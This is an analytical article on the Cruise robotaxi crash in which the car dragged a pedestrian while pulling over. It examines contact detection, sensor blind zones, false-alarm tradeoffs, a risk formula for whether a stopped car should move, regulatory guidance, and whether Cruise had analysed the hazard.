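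This should prevent many false alarms, since the software can ignore a pothole when nobody is nearby. But the driving sensors have to detect the person first. If they have lost track of her, the software may never check for contact, and if they get her position wrong, it may check the wrong part of the car.

Cruise's software had a related weakness because it relied on tracking data to locate the impact. Redactions in the Exponent report hide much of the information about the contact-sensing hardware, and it is unclear whether any of that hardware could have contradicted the tracking data.

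### Where is the person now?

Locating the person is the hardest part because the impact moves them, often to a place the sensors cannot see. The contact leaves a record, such as a spike in acceleration, that software can examine afterward. But the person's position keeps changing, and the car needs to know where they are for as long as the car might move.

A lidar on the roof might sit 6 feet above the road and 6 feet behind the front edge of a hood that is 3 feet high. Its line of sight drops 3 feet by the time it clears the hood, so it reaches the road another 6 feet ahead of the car. A standing adult in that gap is visible from about the waist up. Someone lying within 4 feet of the bumper, with a body about a foot high, can be completely hidden. Lower sensors can cover much of this area, but sensors that look outward from the bodywork do not see far under the car.

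Even a visible person may be hard to recognize, since the training data probably contains few people lying down. A person on the ground is low and wide, with limbs at unusual angles, and the car may hide half the body. Perception software also commonly removes lidar points that belong to the road or the car, so it could remove points from an arm flat on the pavement or a leg against the bumper.

Developers can stage such scenes with dummies or simulate them, but it's difficult to cover the full range of positions, clothing and partial views. Giving the car a better view would therefore solve only part of the problem. One of the Cruise car's cameras had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout the dragging, and the ADS still did not track them.

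Tracking tends to fail at the moment of impact as well. A tracker predicts where each object will be next and looks for a matching detection there. It can follow a person who walks at a steady pace, but another car may throw that person several feet in an unexpected direction. The tracker may then treat the person as a new object with no history, or delete the old object after too many frames without a match. Deleting lost objects makes sense in ordinary traffic, where most of them have gone out of view.

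After a collision, it can be a grave mistake to assume that a person the car no longer detects is gone, because an empty reading is weak evidence unless the sensors cover the space where she might be. In an invented example, a pedestrian disappears just in front of the bumper, and there is a 50% chance that she is under the car. The sensors then detect nobody. If they would detect a person under the car only 10% of the time, that reading lowers the chance from 50% to just 47%. If they would detect her 95% of the time, it lowers the chance to about 5%.

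Zoox had this problem too. It recalled its software in 2025 because a stationary or very slow car could lose track of a person lying right beside it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025).

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is for the software to keep a person in memory after the sensors lose track of her. It would store her last known position and the area she could have reached since, until the sensors found her elsewhere or had a clear view of the whole area. If part of that area is under the car and no sensor covers it, a human would have to check.

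This rule would sometimes make the car wait for people who are no longer there. People often disappear behind parked vans, and a car that waited for each of them to reappear would hardly move. Engineers could limit the rule to people who vanish within a few feet of the car, or at about the same time as a jolt. That would greatly reduce pointless waits, but it would miss a person whom the tracker lost a second or two earlier. The rule therefore has to cover people who were recently in danger, including someone whom another vehicle has just hit.

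Near-field sensors, such as short-range cameras or radar mounted low on the bodywork, can shrink the blind zones. Sensors under the car could check the space that matters most, but they would be exposed to road dirt, water and stones. Each sensor needs cleaning and calibration, and a faulty one could leave the car unable to confirm that it is safe to move.

Underbody sensors would also detect many objects other than people. In one crash report that NHTSA collected, a hand truck fell off a trailer and struck the underside of a Waymo car. Engineers would still have to train the software to recognize a partly hidden person from under the car.

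A driverless car can also use an impact detector that works separately from the main perception system. NHTSA's recall report describes one at Zoox that runs in parallel and alerts remote staff to a suspected impact. Continental presents its contact sensors as a second, redundant signal path. Such a detector can detect a collision with someone the cameras and lidar never tracked. But it adds hardware and false alarms, and if it only sends an alert, the car may move before anybody responds.

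The detector also has to locate the impact independently of the car's object tracking, which Cruise's collision detection subsystem did not do. A separate front-bumper sensor could have provided a second measurement, but it would have helped only if the software gave it enough weight to override the tracking.

Finally, engineers can make the software assume the worst when it is uncertain. Cruise did this with the type of object, but the dangerous error on October 2 was about location. The software could also treat an impact as frontal whenever it might have been, and assume a person is under the car whenever she might be. The car would then make extra stops for plastic bags and cardboard boxes. A short stop is usually worth it to avoid driving over someone, although that depends on where the car is standing.

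### False alarms and missed contacts

Every detector needs a threshold, and a lower one catches more real contacts but also causes more false alarms. The table below uses invented figures for a fleet that drives 100 million miles, hits 100 people and experiences one harmless jolt per mile.

| Threshold | Real contacts detected | Real contacts missed | Harmless jolts that cause an alarm | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
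|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 7% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 38% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one finds 35 more people and adds 9,900 false alarms, about 283 for each extra person. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much disruption each alarm causes. If each one takes a minute of a remote worker's time, the low threshold requires about 170 hours of work over the 100 million miles. Each alarm might also stop the car in traffic for that minute, which is more disruptive and harder to quantify.

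The problem is worse because serious collisions are rare. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with the faulty software once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the low threshold in the table, remote staff would deal with 1,000 to 10,000 false alarms between one such collision and the next. After that many, they may start to dismiss alarms quickly. According to Waymo's *What to do after a collision*, a support team reviews and confirms each crash that one of its cars detects, so staff already make this kind of judgment.

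Combining sensors can improve the tradeoff. Suppose two detectors each perform as a single detector does at the low threshold, and their errors are independent. If the software requires both to respond, it detects about 90% of contacts, and false alarms fall from 10,000 to 1. If it requires only one, it detects 99.75% of contacts but raises about 20,000 false alarms.

Real detectors would do worse than this, because one pothole can falsely trigger both an accelerometer and a microphone, and an impact too soft for one to detect may also be too soft for the other. Combining sensors helps most when they work on different principles, as a pressure hose and a camera do.

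Measured detection rates are scarce, but one recent result comes from forklifts, which also have slow impacts that change their speed very little. Ramaut, Buyle and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Power Impact Detection and Localization on Forklifts Using Wireless IMU Sensors*, fitted an accelerometer unit at each end of a forklift and staged ten collisions at its rear corners. The software picked out jolts above 5 m/s², then checked their length and direction. It classed a short jolt as a collision if the sideways shaking exceeded the vertical shaking, because rough ground tends to cause more vertical shaking.

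The software labeled six of the ten impacts as collisions, all at the correct corner, and the others as minor vibrations. Ramaut and colleagues conclude that it reliably handles medium and hard collisions. But their log lists seven hard impacts, so the software must have labeled at least one of them a minor vibration. It reported no false collisions in tests of bumpy driving, braking or loading, though it twice classified fast driving over bumps as braking.

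With only ten trials, six successes are consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The team also chose its thresholds using the data it collected, so a different forklift or surface could give worse results. The experiment shows how easily a modest impact can be mistaken for vibration, but its 60% detection rate should not be applied to robotaxis, which have far more sensors.

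Weyde's presentation shows clear signals from individual dummy tests but gives no overall detection rate for the proposed jerk thresholds. The German project also compared its tests with normal driving in Berlin and with 9,535 crash-recorder records from official vehicles, including some of events other than crashes. Counting false alarms requires this kind of data, and Weyde calls for more tests before anyone chooses a threshold.

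No robotaxi company appears to have published how often its cars detect contact with a person or raise a false alarm. The recall reports from Cruise and Zoox give neither figure. There also seem to be no public data on how often robotaxis detect a person underneath them.

Missed contacts are also difficult to count, since a company may learn of one only if somebody complains. In a crash report from NHTSA (2024), Waymo said it had received an allegation that one of its cars had been in a low-speed collision with a pedestrian in Los Angeles, but its account says only that the pedestrian "may have made contact" with the side of the car. In another case, from July 2024, a cyclist touched a stationary car with a hand and then fell, which Waymo reported as an "alleged collision". A company that cannot always tell whether there was a collision, even with the car's recordings, will struggle to label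 the examples needed to train a detector or to measure how many contacts the detector misses.

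## After a crash, should the car stay where it is or move?

Other drivers may hit a robotaxi that stays in a traffic lane after a collision, and it may delay an ambulance, perhaps the one coming to the crash. But if the car moves before anyone has found the injured person, it can turn a minor injury into a serious one.

### What ordinary cars do after an impact

Engineers use "secondary collision" to mean either a later impact in the same crash, as when a car bounces off a van and then hits a tree, or a new crash, when other traffic runs into the scene. Only the risk of a new crash gives a stationary car a reason to move, but the detailed figures available are about later impacts in the same crash.

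Crashes with more than one impact tend to be deadlier. Vitet and Schebdat, in *Safety Benefit Evaluation of Secondary Collision Mitigation Braking*, studied 24,333 crashed cars in a German database of reconstructed accidents. Only 21.5% of the cars had more than one impact, but those cars accounted for 53% of the deaths. Among cars whose speed changed by 18 to 56 km/h (11 to 35 mph) in a single impact, there were about 1.2 deaths per 100 cars. When a second impact in the same range followed, there were 7.9 deaths per 100 cars. The range is wide, so some of that gap may come from harder first impacts.

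Automatic post-collision braking is meant to prevent later impacts by braking the car after a severe collision, when the driver may be hurt or may no longer have a foot on the brake. Oga, Sakurai and colleagues found in Japanese drive-recorder data that the impact interrupted the driver's braking in 64% of rear-end collisions.

To stop before it hits the next obstacle, the car must slow at a rate of at least v²/2d, where v is its speed after the first impact and d is the distance to the obstacle. A car that leaves the first impact at 50 km/h (31 mph) with 20 meters to spare needs about 0.49 g, roughly half the acceleration of gravity. It would stop in time if it braked at 0.6 g but not at 0.3 g.

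Vitet and Schebdat, who worked for General Motors, applied this test to 1,848 later impacts and rollovers. Braking at 0.3 g would have avoided 9% of them, 0.6 g would have avoided 29%, and 1.0 g, which needs perfect conditions, would have avoided 55%. Braking at 0.6 g would have prevented 64 of the 196 later impacts with vulnerable road users. They infer that braking at 0.6 g might have prevented about 6% of all deaths in their data. These figures are calculated from past crashes, and neither Vitet and Schebdat nor Oga and colleagues measured what happened to cars that had the feature.

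This is good evidence for stopping, but not much evidence on whether to move again. The calculation assumes that the extra braking causes no new impacts, so it leaves out crashes in which another driver hits the stopped car. It also assumes that the feature activates only when the car's speed changes by more than 18 km/h, which is far more than hitting a pedestrian would cause.

Volvo Cars' handbook page *Post-impact braking* describes a similar division of labor. After a severe collision, the car brakes to a stop, applies the parking brake and leaves its hazard lights on. The driver can override the braking by pressing the accelerator and choose a safe place to stop. Volvo automated the stop but left any further movement to the driver, whereas Cruise automated both.

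### How dangerous is a stationary robotaxi?

The most direct evidence comes from Cruise's own cars. In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Cruise vehicles that braked too hard or became immobilized in traffic. It closed the case in August 2024 after finding that none of the immobilizations it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. It concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the car was standing and whether its hazard lights had come on.

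That result is reassuring, but NHTSA's closing summary doesn't give the number of immobilizations. Even zero crashes in 100 immobilizations would be consistent with a true crash rate of up to about 3%. The cars were also driving mostly in cities, so we can't assume the same result on motorways.

Hard braking had a worse record. NHTSA counted 7,632 hard-braking events, whether or not the braking was appropriate, and found that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. It makes sense that stopping abruptly would be more dangerous than standing still, since a driver who comes upon a stationary car with flashing lights usually has time to react. A robotaxi deciding whether to pull over after a crash has already made its abrupt stop.

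### The pressure to clear the street

In 2023, Cruise was hearing mostly about the problems that stopped robotaxis caused. San Francisco's emergency responders had reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxis interfering with their work, according to Koopman and Widen, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Nobody had definitively linked any of these incidents to harm to a person, but they delayed and distracted crews. Eleven of the 74 were in or around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with some of the busiest emergency services in the country.

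Robotaxis also stopped in groups and blocked streets. In August 2023, a line of Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach neighborhood. This was attributed to a concert overloading the cellular network, though the concert was not on that street. The hearings on Cruise's permit were contentious, and a week after the company won approval, one of its cars collided with a fire truck.

Koopman conjectures that this criticism may have influenced the design decisions behind the pullover. This is plausible, because a blocked street draws complaints and video footage the same day, while a company gets almost no feedback about the danger of moving after a collision until someone is trapped under a car.

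Still, the complaints don't justify what the car did. They were about cars that blocked the street for minutes or longer, while the Cruise car on October 2 waited about 0.05 seconds before it moved again. Waiting a hundred times as long would have blocked the street for only five seconds.

### The case for holding still

Koopman accepts that a robotaxi should normally clear the lane quickly. But he argues that after a collision, the possible situations are too varied and uncertain for the car to do this on its own. He says the car should move only when the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the car.

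Staying still unnecessarily is also the easier mistake to correct, because a remote worker can tell the car to move. When a car moves but should have stayed still, the injury happens before anyone can intervene.

This is the background to Koopman's criticism of the minimal risk condition, which he calls "at best, a relative statement". The curb may well be a safer place to end up than the lane, but that comparison leaves out the risk of moving from one to the other. On October 2, the car was moving to a supposedly safer position, and the danger to the pedestrian came entirely from that move.

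Koopman and Widen point out that stopping too readily can also be dangerous. A car that is unsure what to do may stop to avoid a crash and end up blocking a fire engine. This lowers the car's own risk of a collision but raises the risk to someone in a burning building several streets away. An MRC can therefore be far from minimal risk, either because reaching it is dangerous or because staying there is.

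The new UN rules' term, "mitigated risk condition", has not closed this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of an April 2026 SAE paper, manufacturers need not report conflicts that occur while a vehicle is reaching the condition. Under that wording, a pullover that hurt someone would still count as successfully reaching the condition, although the crash might have to be reported under other rules. In September 2026, Britain submitted a paper that lists collisions among the reasons for entering the condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the British paper leaves open the definition, the risk assessment and the vehicle's obligations afterward.

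### Comparing the two risks

A simple inequality helps to show when moving makes sense. The car should move only if

p × H(move) < r × T × H(stay)

Here p is the chance that a person is under or against the car, and H(move) is the harm the car would do by moving if someone is there. The rate r is how often other vehicles hit a car stopped in that spot, T is how long the car would wait for confirmation that it is clear, and H(stay) is the average harm from such a crash.

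The figures below are invented for illustration. Harm is measured in serious injuries, so 0.05 means one serious injury in every 20 crashes.

| | City street | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of secondary crashes, r | 1 in 1,000 per minute | 1 in 100 per minute |
| Wait, T | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Harm from a secondary crash, H(stay) | 0.05 | 2 |
| Harm from moving over a person, H(move) | 1 | 1 |
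| Expected harm from waiting | 0.000025 | 0.01 |
| Move only if p is below | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100 |

Suppose two cars have collided and nobody was on foot nearby, so p is perhaps 1 in 10,000. The robotaxi should move at once on the motorway and wait half a minute on the city street. If it has hit a pedestrian and lost track of her, p might be 30%, and it should stay still in both places. With these figures, moving would become the better choice only if the wait reached 15 minutes on the motorway or 100 hours on the city street.

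The gap is so large that the advice for a car that has hit a pedestrian would be the same even if the city street's crash rate were 100 times higher.

Here, p is the chance that the person is under or against the car, given that the car has just hit her. The rate in Cruise's recall report, one serious collision of this kind every 10 million to 100 million miles, is the wrong figure for p because it is the chance per mile of driving, and the collision has already happened when the car is deciding whether to pull over. So p can be quite high even though such collisions are extremely rare.

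The right-hand side can also be too large, because it should include only the risk that moving the car would remove. The Cruise car was already in the lane nearest the curb, so pulling over could have done little to reduce its exposure. And when someone is lying injured in the road, the lane will be closed for a while anyway so paramedics can work. Moving the car is most dangerous in these cases, and it also has the least benefit.

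The right-hand side should also include delays to emergency vehicles. Suppose an emergency vehicle needs the lane in 1 out of every 1,000 minutes, and delaying it causes 0.02 serious injuries on average. Half a minute of waiting then adds 0.00001 to the expected harm. This raises the city-street threshold from 1 in 40,000 to about 1 in 29,000, which does not change the decision for a car that has hit a pedestrian. The effect would be larger near a fire station or if ten robotaxis were blocking the same street.

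A more serious complication is that waiting helps only if somebody can find the person. If the check would find her only 10% of the time, the wait prevents a tenth as much harm, and the thresholds become 1 in 4,000 for the city street and 1 in 10 for the motorway. At 30%, a car that has hit a pedestrian should still wait, and it should not drive off afterwards just because a poor check found nothing.

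### Should the car do this calculation itself?

After hitting a person, the car probably shouldn't use the formula to decide whether to move. It would have to estimate p from its tracking. On October 2 the tracking had lost the pedestrian, so the estimate would have been far too low. The formula is more useful to engineers, who can work through it in advance and turn the result into a fixed rule.

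Koopman and Widen's broader argument for fixed rules is that safety should mean satisfying a set of constraints, and minimizing total risk is only one of them. A designer who looks only at total risk could accept a few dragged pedestrians in exchange for fewer rear-end collisions, and many people would find that unacceptable even if it lowered total risk.

Rules can conflict, though. One of their example rules is that a robotaxi should pull out of the travel lanes whenever a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the software's estimate of collision risk. Taken literally, this rule would make a car drive over a person underneath it as rescuers arrived. The rule against moving before locating the injured person would have to take priority.

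### What should allow the car to move again?

There are at least four possible conditions for restarting. They differ mainly in how much they rely on the software having understood the collision.

| Condition | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hold after any contact with a person until responders release the car | The software doesn't need to know where the impact was | It needs to recognize that it hit a person, and the wait may be long |
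| Wait for remote confirmation | Usually a short wait | Staff see only what the cameras show, and the connection may fail |
| Require positive evidence that the space is clear | Works without outside help | Needs sensors that cover the area under the car |
| Block propulsion through an independent channel | A perception error can't release the car | Needs its own contact sensor, and false alarms strand the car |

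A rule to stay put after any contact with a person would have kept the Cruise car still. Its software put the object it had hit in the same group as pedestrians, and the rule would not have depended on the software's mistaken side-impact label. Responders were on the scene eight minutes after the crash, so the car would have waited about that long for them, and it stood there at least that long anyway.

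Remote confirmation would usually be quicker. The live connection to the Cruise car began within five seconds, and a worker might need another 20 or 30 seconds to check the cameras and decide. The worker would have to keep the car still by default, since the cameras may not show the space underneath it. The company also needs enough staff to answer at busy times, or T grows with every car in the queue.

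Koopman points out that a safety supervisor in the car could have prevented the dragging. A supervisor on board makes T in the formula very short and can get out and look, so removing supervisors made it harder to decide whether the car should stay or move.

A clear-space rule would have kept the Cruise car stopped only if the rule required sensors to cover the whole area, including under the car. It would still have allowed the car to move if it accepted a lack of tracked objects as evidence that the space was clear.

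Of the four measures, blocking propulsion protects best against software errors. After a suspected contact, a separate device could hold the parking brake or cut power to the motor until a person released it. The ADS might still command the car to pull over, but the car would not respond. The wheel-speed fault that ended the dragging had a similar effect by accident, but this device would be designed to act before the car moved.

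It would also be the most disruptive if it were too sensitive, because a pothole could leave a car stopped in a busy lane. A sensible arrangement would combine an independent block after any contact that might involve a person, a remote worker who can release it, and sensors that show the worker the space under the car. If the worker can't tell whether someone is there, the car would wait for somebody at the scene to check.

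Limiting the car's speed is a weaker safeguard. The European Commission's rules allow an on-board or remote operator to ask a vehicle that has stopped after a minimal risk maneuver to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h (3.7 mph). That is about half the top speed of Cruise's pullover, but a car at 6 km/h covers 20 feet in under four seconds. The protection comes from having a person request the move and depends on what that person can see.

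### Lost connections and fire

If the car has to wait for remote staff and the connection fails, T has no obvious limit. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen if an earthquake or a power cut disrupted communications across a city. Many robotaxis might stop at once, when emergency vehicles most needed the streets.

The formula suggests different rules for different degrees of suspicion. If the expected wait on the city street in the table is an hour, the threshold for moving rises to about 1 in 330. A car that detected an odd jolt with nobody nearby could reasonably move on after a long silence, but one that has hit a pedestrian and lost track of her should stay put however long the silence lasts.

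Companies can also make waiting less harmful without moving the car. Hazard lights make a secondary crash less likely, and a backup connection through a second network shortens the wait. Koopman and Widen suggest keeping other robotaxis off a road where one is already stuck, which would keep a single blocked lane from stranding many more.

Fire, the usual objection to a strict rule against moving, is a weaker objection than it first appears. If the robotaxi itself is burning, driving away doesn't separate the passengers from the fire. They need to get out, which is easier when the car is stationary. Moving does help when the fire is in another vehicle nearby. Vitet and Schebdat found too few fires after multiple impacts to analyze them, so there is little basis for designing the normal response around fire.

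Some situations justify moving immediately. If the car is on a railroad crossing and a train is approaching, a second collision is almost certain unless it moves, and the train would also hit anyone underneath. An exception like this should require specific evidence of the danger, not just a general preference for clearing the lane.

Regulators are also considering exceptions. A 2026 proposal for guidance to the UN rules, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would clarify that a vehicle may move after a collision, if it needs to, before anyone has verified whether its ADS is working. That seems reasonable for a car on a railroad crossing, but an exception to checking the ADS should not become permission to skip checking whether someone is trapped.

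### What the industry and regulators recommend

The most specific guidance on this choice is the best practice that the AVSC published in March 2025, 17 months after the San Francisco crash. It is 21 pages long, but only the abstract is public. According to the abstract, it divides a crash into five stages, gives examples of suitable behavior just after impact, and recommends how to make and evaluate decisions. It also describes three dependencies that affect what the vehicle should do, and pairs them with scenarios and questions and answers.

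The abstract does not name the stages, the dependencies or the scenarios. It mentions both sides of this tradeoff, further injuries and secondary crashes, as harms that the right behavior can reduce, but does not explain which to prioritize when they conflict. A member of the public therefore can't tell from the abstract whether the industry's advice would have kept the Cruise car still.

In July 2026, NHTSA began the first update of US federal guidance on automated vehicles since 2017, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The update will cover remote assistance and may include a chapter on post-crash behavior. The guidance will be voluntary, and the agency is taking comments until July 31, 2027.

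The UN regulation is further along but not yet in force. A July 30 notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the participating countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. In October, Britain proposed that the countries first agree on what they mean by remote support. They might then develop requirements for what a vehicle should do when expected help from remote staff doesn't arrive.

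## Had Cruise analyzed what its cars would do after a crash?

Cruise had analyzed at least part of what its cars would do after a crash, since they ran software designed to choose a response to a collision. But the documents that Cruise and its investigators published do not show that anyone had identified driving off with a person under the car as a hazard, or had built a safeguard against it.

### What Cruise had planned for

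Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that it had designed the ADS to respond to a collision with a maneuver that would minimize safety risks "and other disruption". In many cases the car would pull out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it stopped. The choice depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The recall covers software going back to October 26, 2021, so Cruise's cars had been making this choice for almost two years before the San Francisco crash.

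Exponent's description of the software shows that its designers had thought about injuries. The software ranked collisions by how likely they were to hurt someone, and it called for an emergency stop after a frontal impact like the one on October 2. Neither commissioned report gives the designers' reasons, but one may have been that a person hit by the front of a car can end up beneath it, while someone hit by the side is more likely to fall clear. If the designers reasoned this way, they had recognized the danger of a person ending up under the car and chose the emergency stop to guard against it.

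Exponent did see Cruise documents on the "design intent and justification" of the company's rules for where a car could pull over, but whatever Exponent wrote about them next is redacted. The documents might explain only which stopping places were acceptable, not when a car should move at all.

Cruise had also worked out what a car should do when part of it failed. Its 2022 safety report, which Exponent quotes, defines five degraded states by how much driving ability the car has left. In the third, the car can still pull over, and in the fifth it can only stop in its lane. The definitions cover the car's equipment and do not mention anyone it might have hit. The car was not in a degraded state when it reached the pedestrian on October 2, so under this scheme it was fully fit to drive.

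### What the documents leave out

Neither commissioned report describes a check for a person under the car before it moves, which would be the obvious safeguard. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked on the afternoon after the crash whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. The fix was meant to make the cars better at detecting pedestrians underneath them or outside the area closest to the car. This suggests that the cars could not reliably detect pedestrians in those positions.

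That morning, Cruise's director of systems integrity had given NHTSA a different impression. A regulator asked whether remote staff could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, and then whether the sensors could too. The director answered yes to both. The second answer was only partly accurate, because the ADS had briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

Someone in the same meeting said that moving was "the last thing you would want to do" with a person trapped under the car. Cruise's staff disagree about whether their colleague or the regulator said it first, and Quinn Emanuel thinks the remark was probably about the rescue. Nobody in the meeting disputed it, but neither of the two reports indicates that Cruise's software had a rule against moving with a person trapped underneath.

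When California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit, it sent a list of questions that the company had to answer before it could return. According to Quinn Emanuel's summary, the DMV asked for changes to Cruise's safety procedures and its hazard analysis involving vulnerable road users. It also asked for a full analysis of whether the car's actions after it had stopped were an unreasonable risk. The first request implies that Cruise had a hazard analysis of some kind, but not that it covered this case.

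Both commissioned reports left out Cruise's safety processes, so neither was meant to answer this question. Exponent also said it had too little time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Redactions remove much of the section of its report on how the cars responded to collisions, where an explanation of the design would most likely appear.

NHTSA closed its investigation on January 14, 2025, because Cruise had recalled the software and had since gone out of business. In its closing summary, the agency did not discuss whether Cruise had analyzed the hazard beforehand.

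Cruise may therefore have had a document that identified this exact danger. No such document appears in the published record, which is only weak evidence that none existed. Cruise had a reason to publicize an analysis that made it look careful, but also a reason to withhold one showing that it had known of the danger and had not controlled it.

### Guidance from 2017 and an answer from 2018

In 2017, six years before the crash, the U.S. Department of Transportation published *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which set out 12 safety elements for developers to consider. The ninth was "Post-Crash ADS Behavior". The guidance was voluntary, but the department believed that the 12 elements represented an industry consensus, so a company developing robotaxis almost certainly knew about the topic.

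However, an engineer could have followed this guidance and still designed something close to Cruise's pullover. Depending on the severity of the crash, the department suggested actions such as "removing motive power", which would have protected the pedestrian, and "moving the vehicle to a safe position off the roadway", which is essentially what the Cruise car tried to do. The department did not explain how to choose between them, and its post-crash section does not mention people outside the vehicle. In a separate section on the minimal risk condition, it preferred a stop outside an active traffic lane.

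The most useful advice was in another section, on system safety, where the U.S. Department of Transportation recommended that developers consider a hazard analysis and listed "undesirable control actions" among the risks their designs should address. An engineer who applied this advice to the ninth element would have had to ask when a car should not pull over after a crash, and one of the first answers would probably have been when a person is under it.

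General Motors, Cruise's parent company, responded to the list in its 2018 *Self-Driving Safety Report*, which describes an earlier generation of the Cruise car. The company wrote that its development and planned deployment "fully addresses all 12 safety elements". After a crash, the car would typically brake to a controlled stop, unlock its doors and turn on its hazard lights. It would also alert an adviser at OnStar, GM's emergency-call service, who would ask whether the passengers needed help and talk to first responders. The post-crash section does not mention pedestrians the car has hit.

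GM's one-page summary does not mention pulling over after a crash either, though Cruise's cars were doing so in many cases by October 2021. GM may have left the maneuver out for brevity, or Cruise may have added it later. If Cruise added it later, the change called for a new hazard analysis, because pulling over creates a risk of dragging someone that staying stopped does not.

GM also listed the methods it used to find hazards, including fault tree analysis, which traces a possible harm back to its causes, and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which looks for risks in each function of a complex system. It combined these with SOTIF analysis of how the car would cope with unpredictable situations. GM and Cruise therefore had suitable methods years before the crash, but GM's report does not show whether anyone applied them to a car that had just hit somebody.

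### Could Cruise have foreseen it?

Some people at Cruise thought regulators expected too much foresight. The technology blogger Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report include chat messages sent after the DMV meeting on October 3. In them, Cruise's deputy general counsel complained that officials seemed to expect the car to predict another driver's hit-and-run and brake accordingly. A vice president replied that officials tended to ask "insane hypotheticals", and the lawyer agreed.

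They were discussing the first impact, not the pullover. In the same exchange, the lawyer said a "bigger concern" was that no regulator had really noticed that the car moved after rolling over the pedestrian. The messages therefore aren't evidence that Cruise considered the dragging unforeseeable.

Even as a defense of the car's behavior before the impact, the phrase is too dismissive. In 2018, General Motors had said that what it called "stacked predictions" were not unusual in San Francisco, such as predicting that the car ahead would brake because a cyclist was about to cut it off. Predicting that a Nissan will hit a pedestrian standing in its lane also requires working out how two other road users will affect each other. That prediction is harder and the event is much rarer, but the DMV's question was reasonable.

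A hazard analysis only needed to consider that someone might be under the car after a collision, which could happen if a cyclist fell in front of it or a pedestrian tripped. It did not need to predict the Nissan, its fleeing driver or the pedestrian's fall from its roof. Cruise described the defect just as generally in its recall report, as involving a pedestrian low on the ground in front of the car, a situation that can arise without a second vehicle.

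Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. Designers in 2021 also had to consider fires, damaged batteries, blocked ambulances and secondary crashes, so a trapped pedestrian was one possibility among many. Two Cruise employees first saw the full video on the afternoon of October 3, during a meeting with city officials. One recalled thinking, "what the hell, why is the car moving again". The danger was obvious to someone watching the video, but that doesn't prove a designer would have pictured it two years earlier.

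### How rare was this kind of crash?

Cruise's leaders initially treated the crash as a freak event. When the safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet, chief executive Kyle Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". He and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify a shutdown, given the fleet's overall safety record.

Early that morning, after learning that the car had moved, Vogt had suggested a different investigation. According to Luu's transcription, he proposed simulating what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's place, which he thought might be "quite powerful". The result might have helped Cruise's public image, but it could not have shown whether the pullover would injure someone else. Staff had also prepared the line "We have not identified a fault in AV response" for that day's NHTSA meeting.

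Cruise then spent about three weeks working out how often the problem could recur. According to its recall report, it searched historical driving data and ran extensive simulations. On October 26 it concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles on average, and it paused its driverless fleet. The California DMV had suspended Cruise's permit two days earlier, which Cruise cites as another reason for the pause.

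The estimate can be turned into a probability. The expected number of events, N, is the miles driven divided by the average distance between events. If the events are independent and occur at a constant rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N).

| Miles driven | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.05 to 0.5 | 5% to 39% |
| 20 million | 0.2 to 2 | 18% to 86% |
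| 100 million | 1 to 10 | 63% to more than 99.9% |

The first row is roughly the distance Cruise's cars had driven by the time of the crash. Cruise was unlucky if the lowest estimated rate is right, but at the highest rate it had a better than one-in-three chance of an event like this. The last row is the distance a hypothetical fleet of 2,000 cars would cover in a year if each drove 50,000 miles. With the same software, that fleet should expect one to ten such events a year.

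The estimate's upper and lower ends differ by a factor of ten, and the recall report does not explain the calculation. The crash can't narrow the range much, because one event in 5 million miles is consistent with a true average anywhere from about one per million miles to one per 200 million.

Still, the table shows why calling a hazard an edge case does not settle whether to fix it. A hazard that a small fleet may never encounter will occur regularly in a large one, and Cruise intended to have a large fleet. On the day Vogt used the phrase, the DMV's director had an appointment at Cruise's offices to discuss expanding the San Francisco fleet. Cruise should have based any decision to accept the risk on the miles it hoped to drive.

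The decision to keep the fleet running for another three weeks is easier to defend. If the cars drove 500,000 miles in that time (an invented figure), the chance of another such event was between 0.5% and 5%. But Vogt did not have this estimate on October 3. Cruise could also have kept the cars running but stopped them from pulling over after any contact with a person. The Quinn Emanuel report does not mention anyone proposing this. By November 2, Cruise had developed a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary.

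Once a car has hit someone, the important rate is how often such collisions leave a person underneath. NHTSA analyzed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified on how its cars avoided pedestrians and behaved after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those conflicts ended in a collision, and three of the collisions caused an injury.

At least one of the five pedestrians ended up under the car and was dragged. Five collisions are too few to give a precise rate, and one in five is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. Even 0.5%, or 1 in 200, is far too high for a car to drive off on a city street without checking whether someone is underneath.

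NHTSA's figures also raise doubts about the safety record Cruise was relying on. Quinn Emanuel repeats a statement from Cruise's blog that the October 2 crash caused the first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles. But NHTSA opened its investigation after two reports of crashes with pedestrians, and its tally appears to count an injury in each. The report on the other crash has a lower serial number, so it probably came first. Cruise may have been using a narrower definition of injury.

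### Overlooked, dismissed or poorly controlled?

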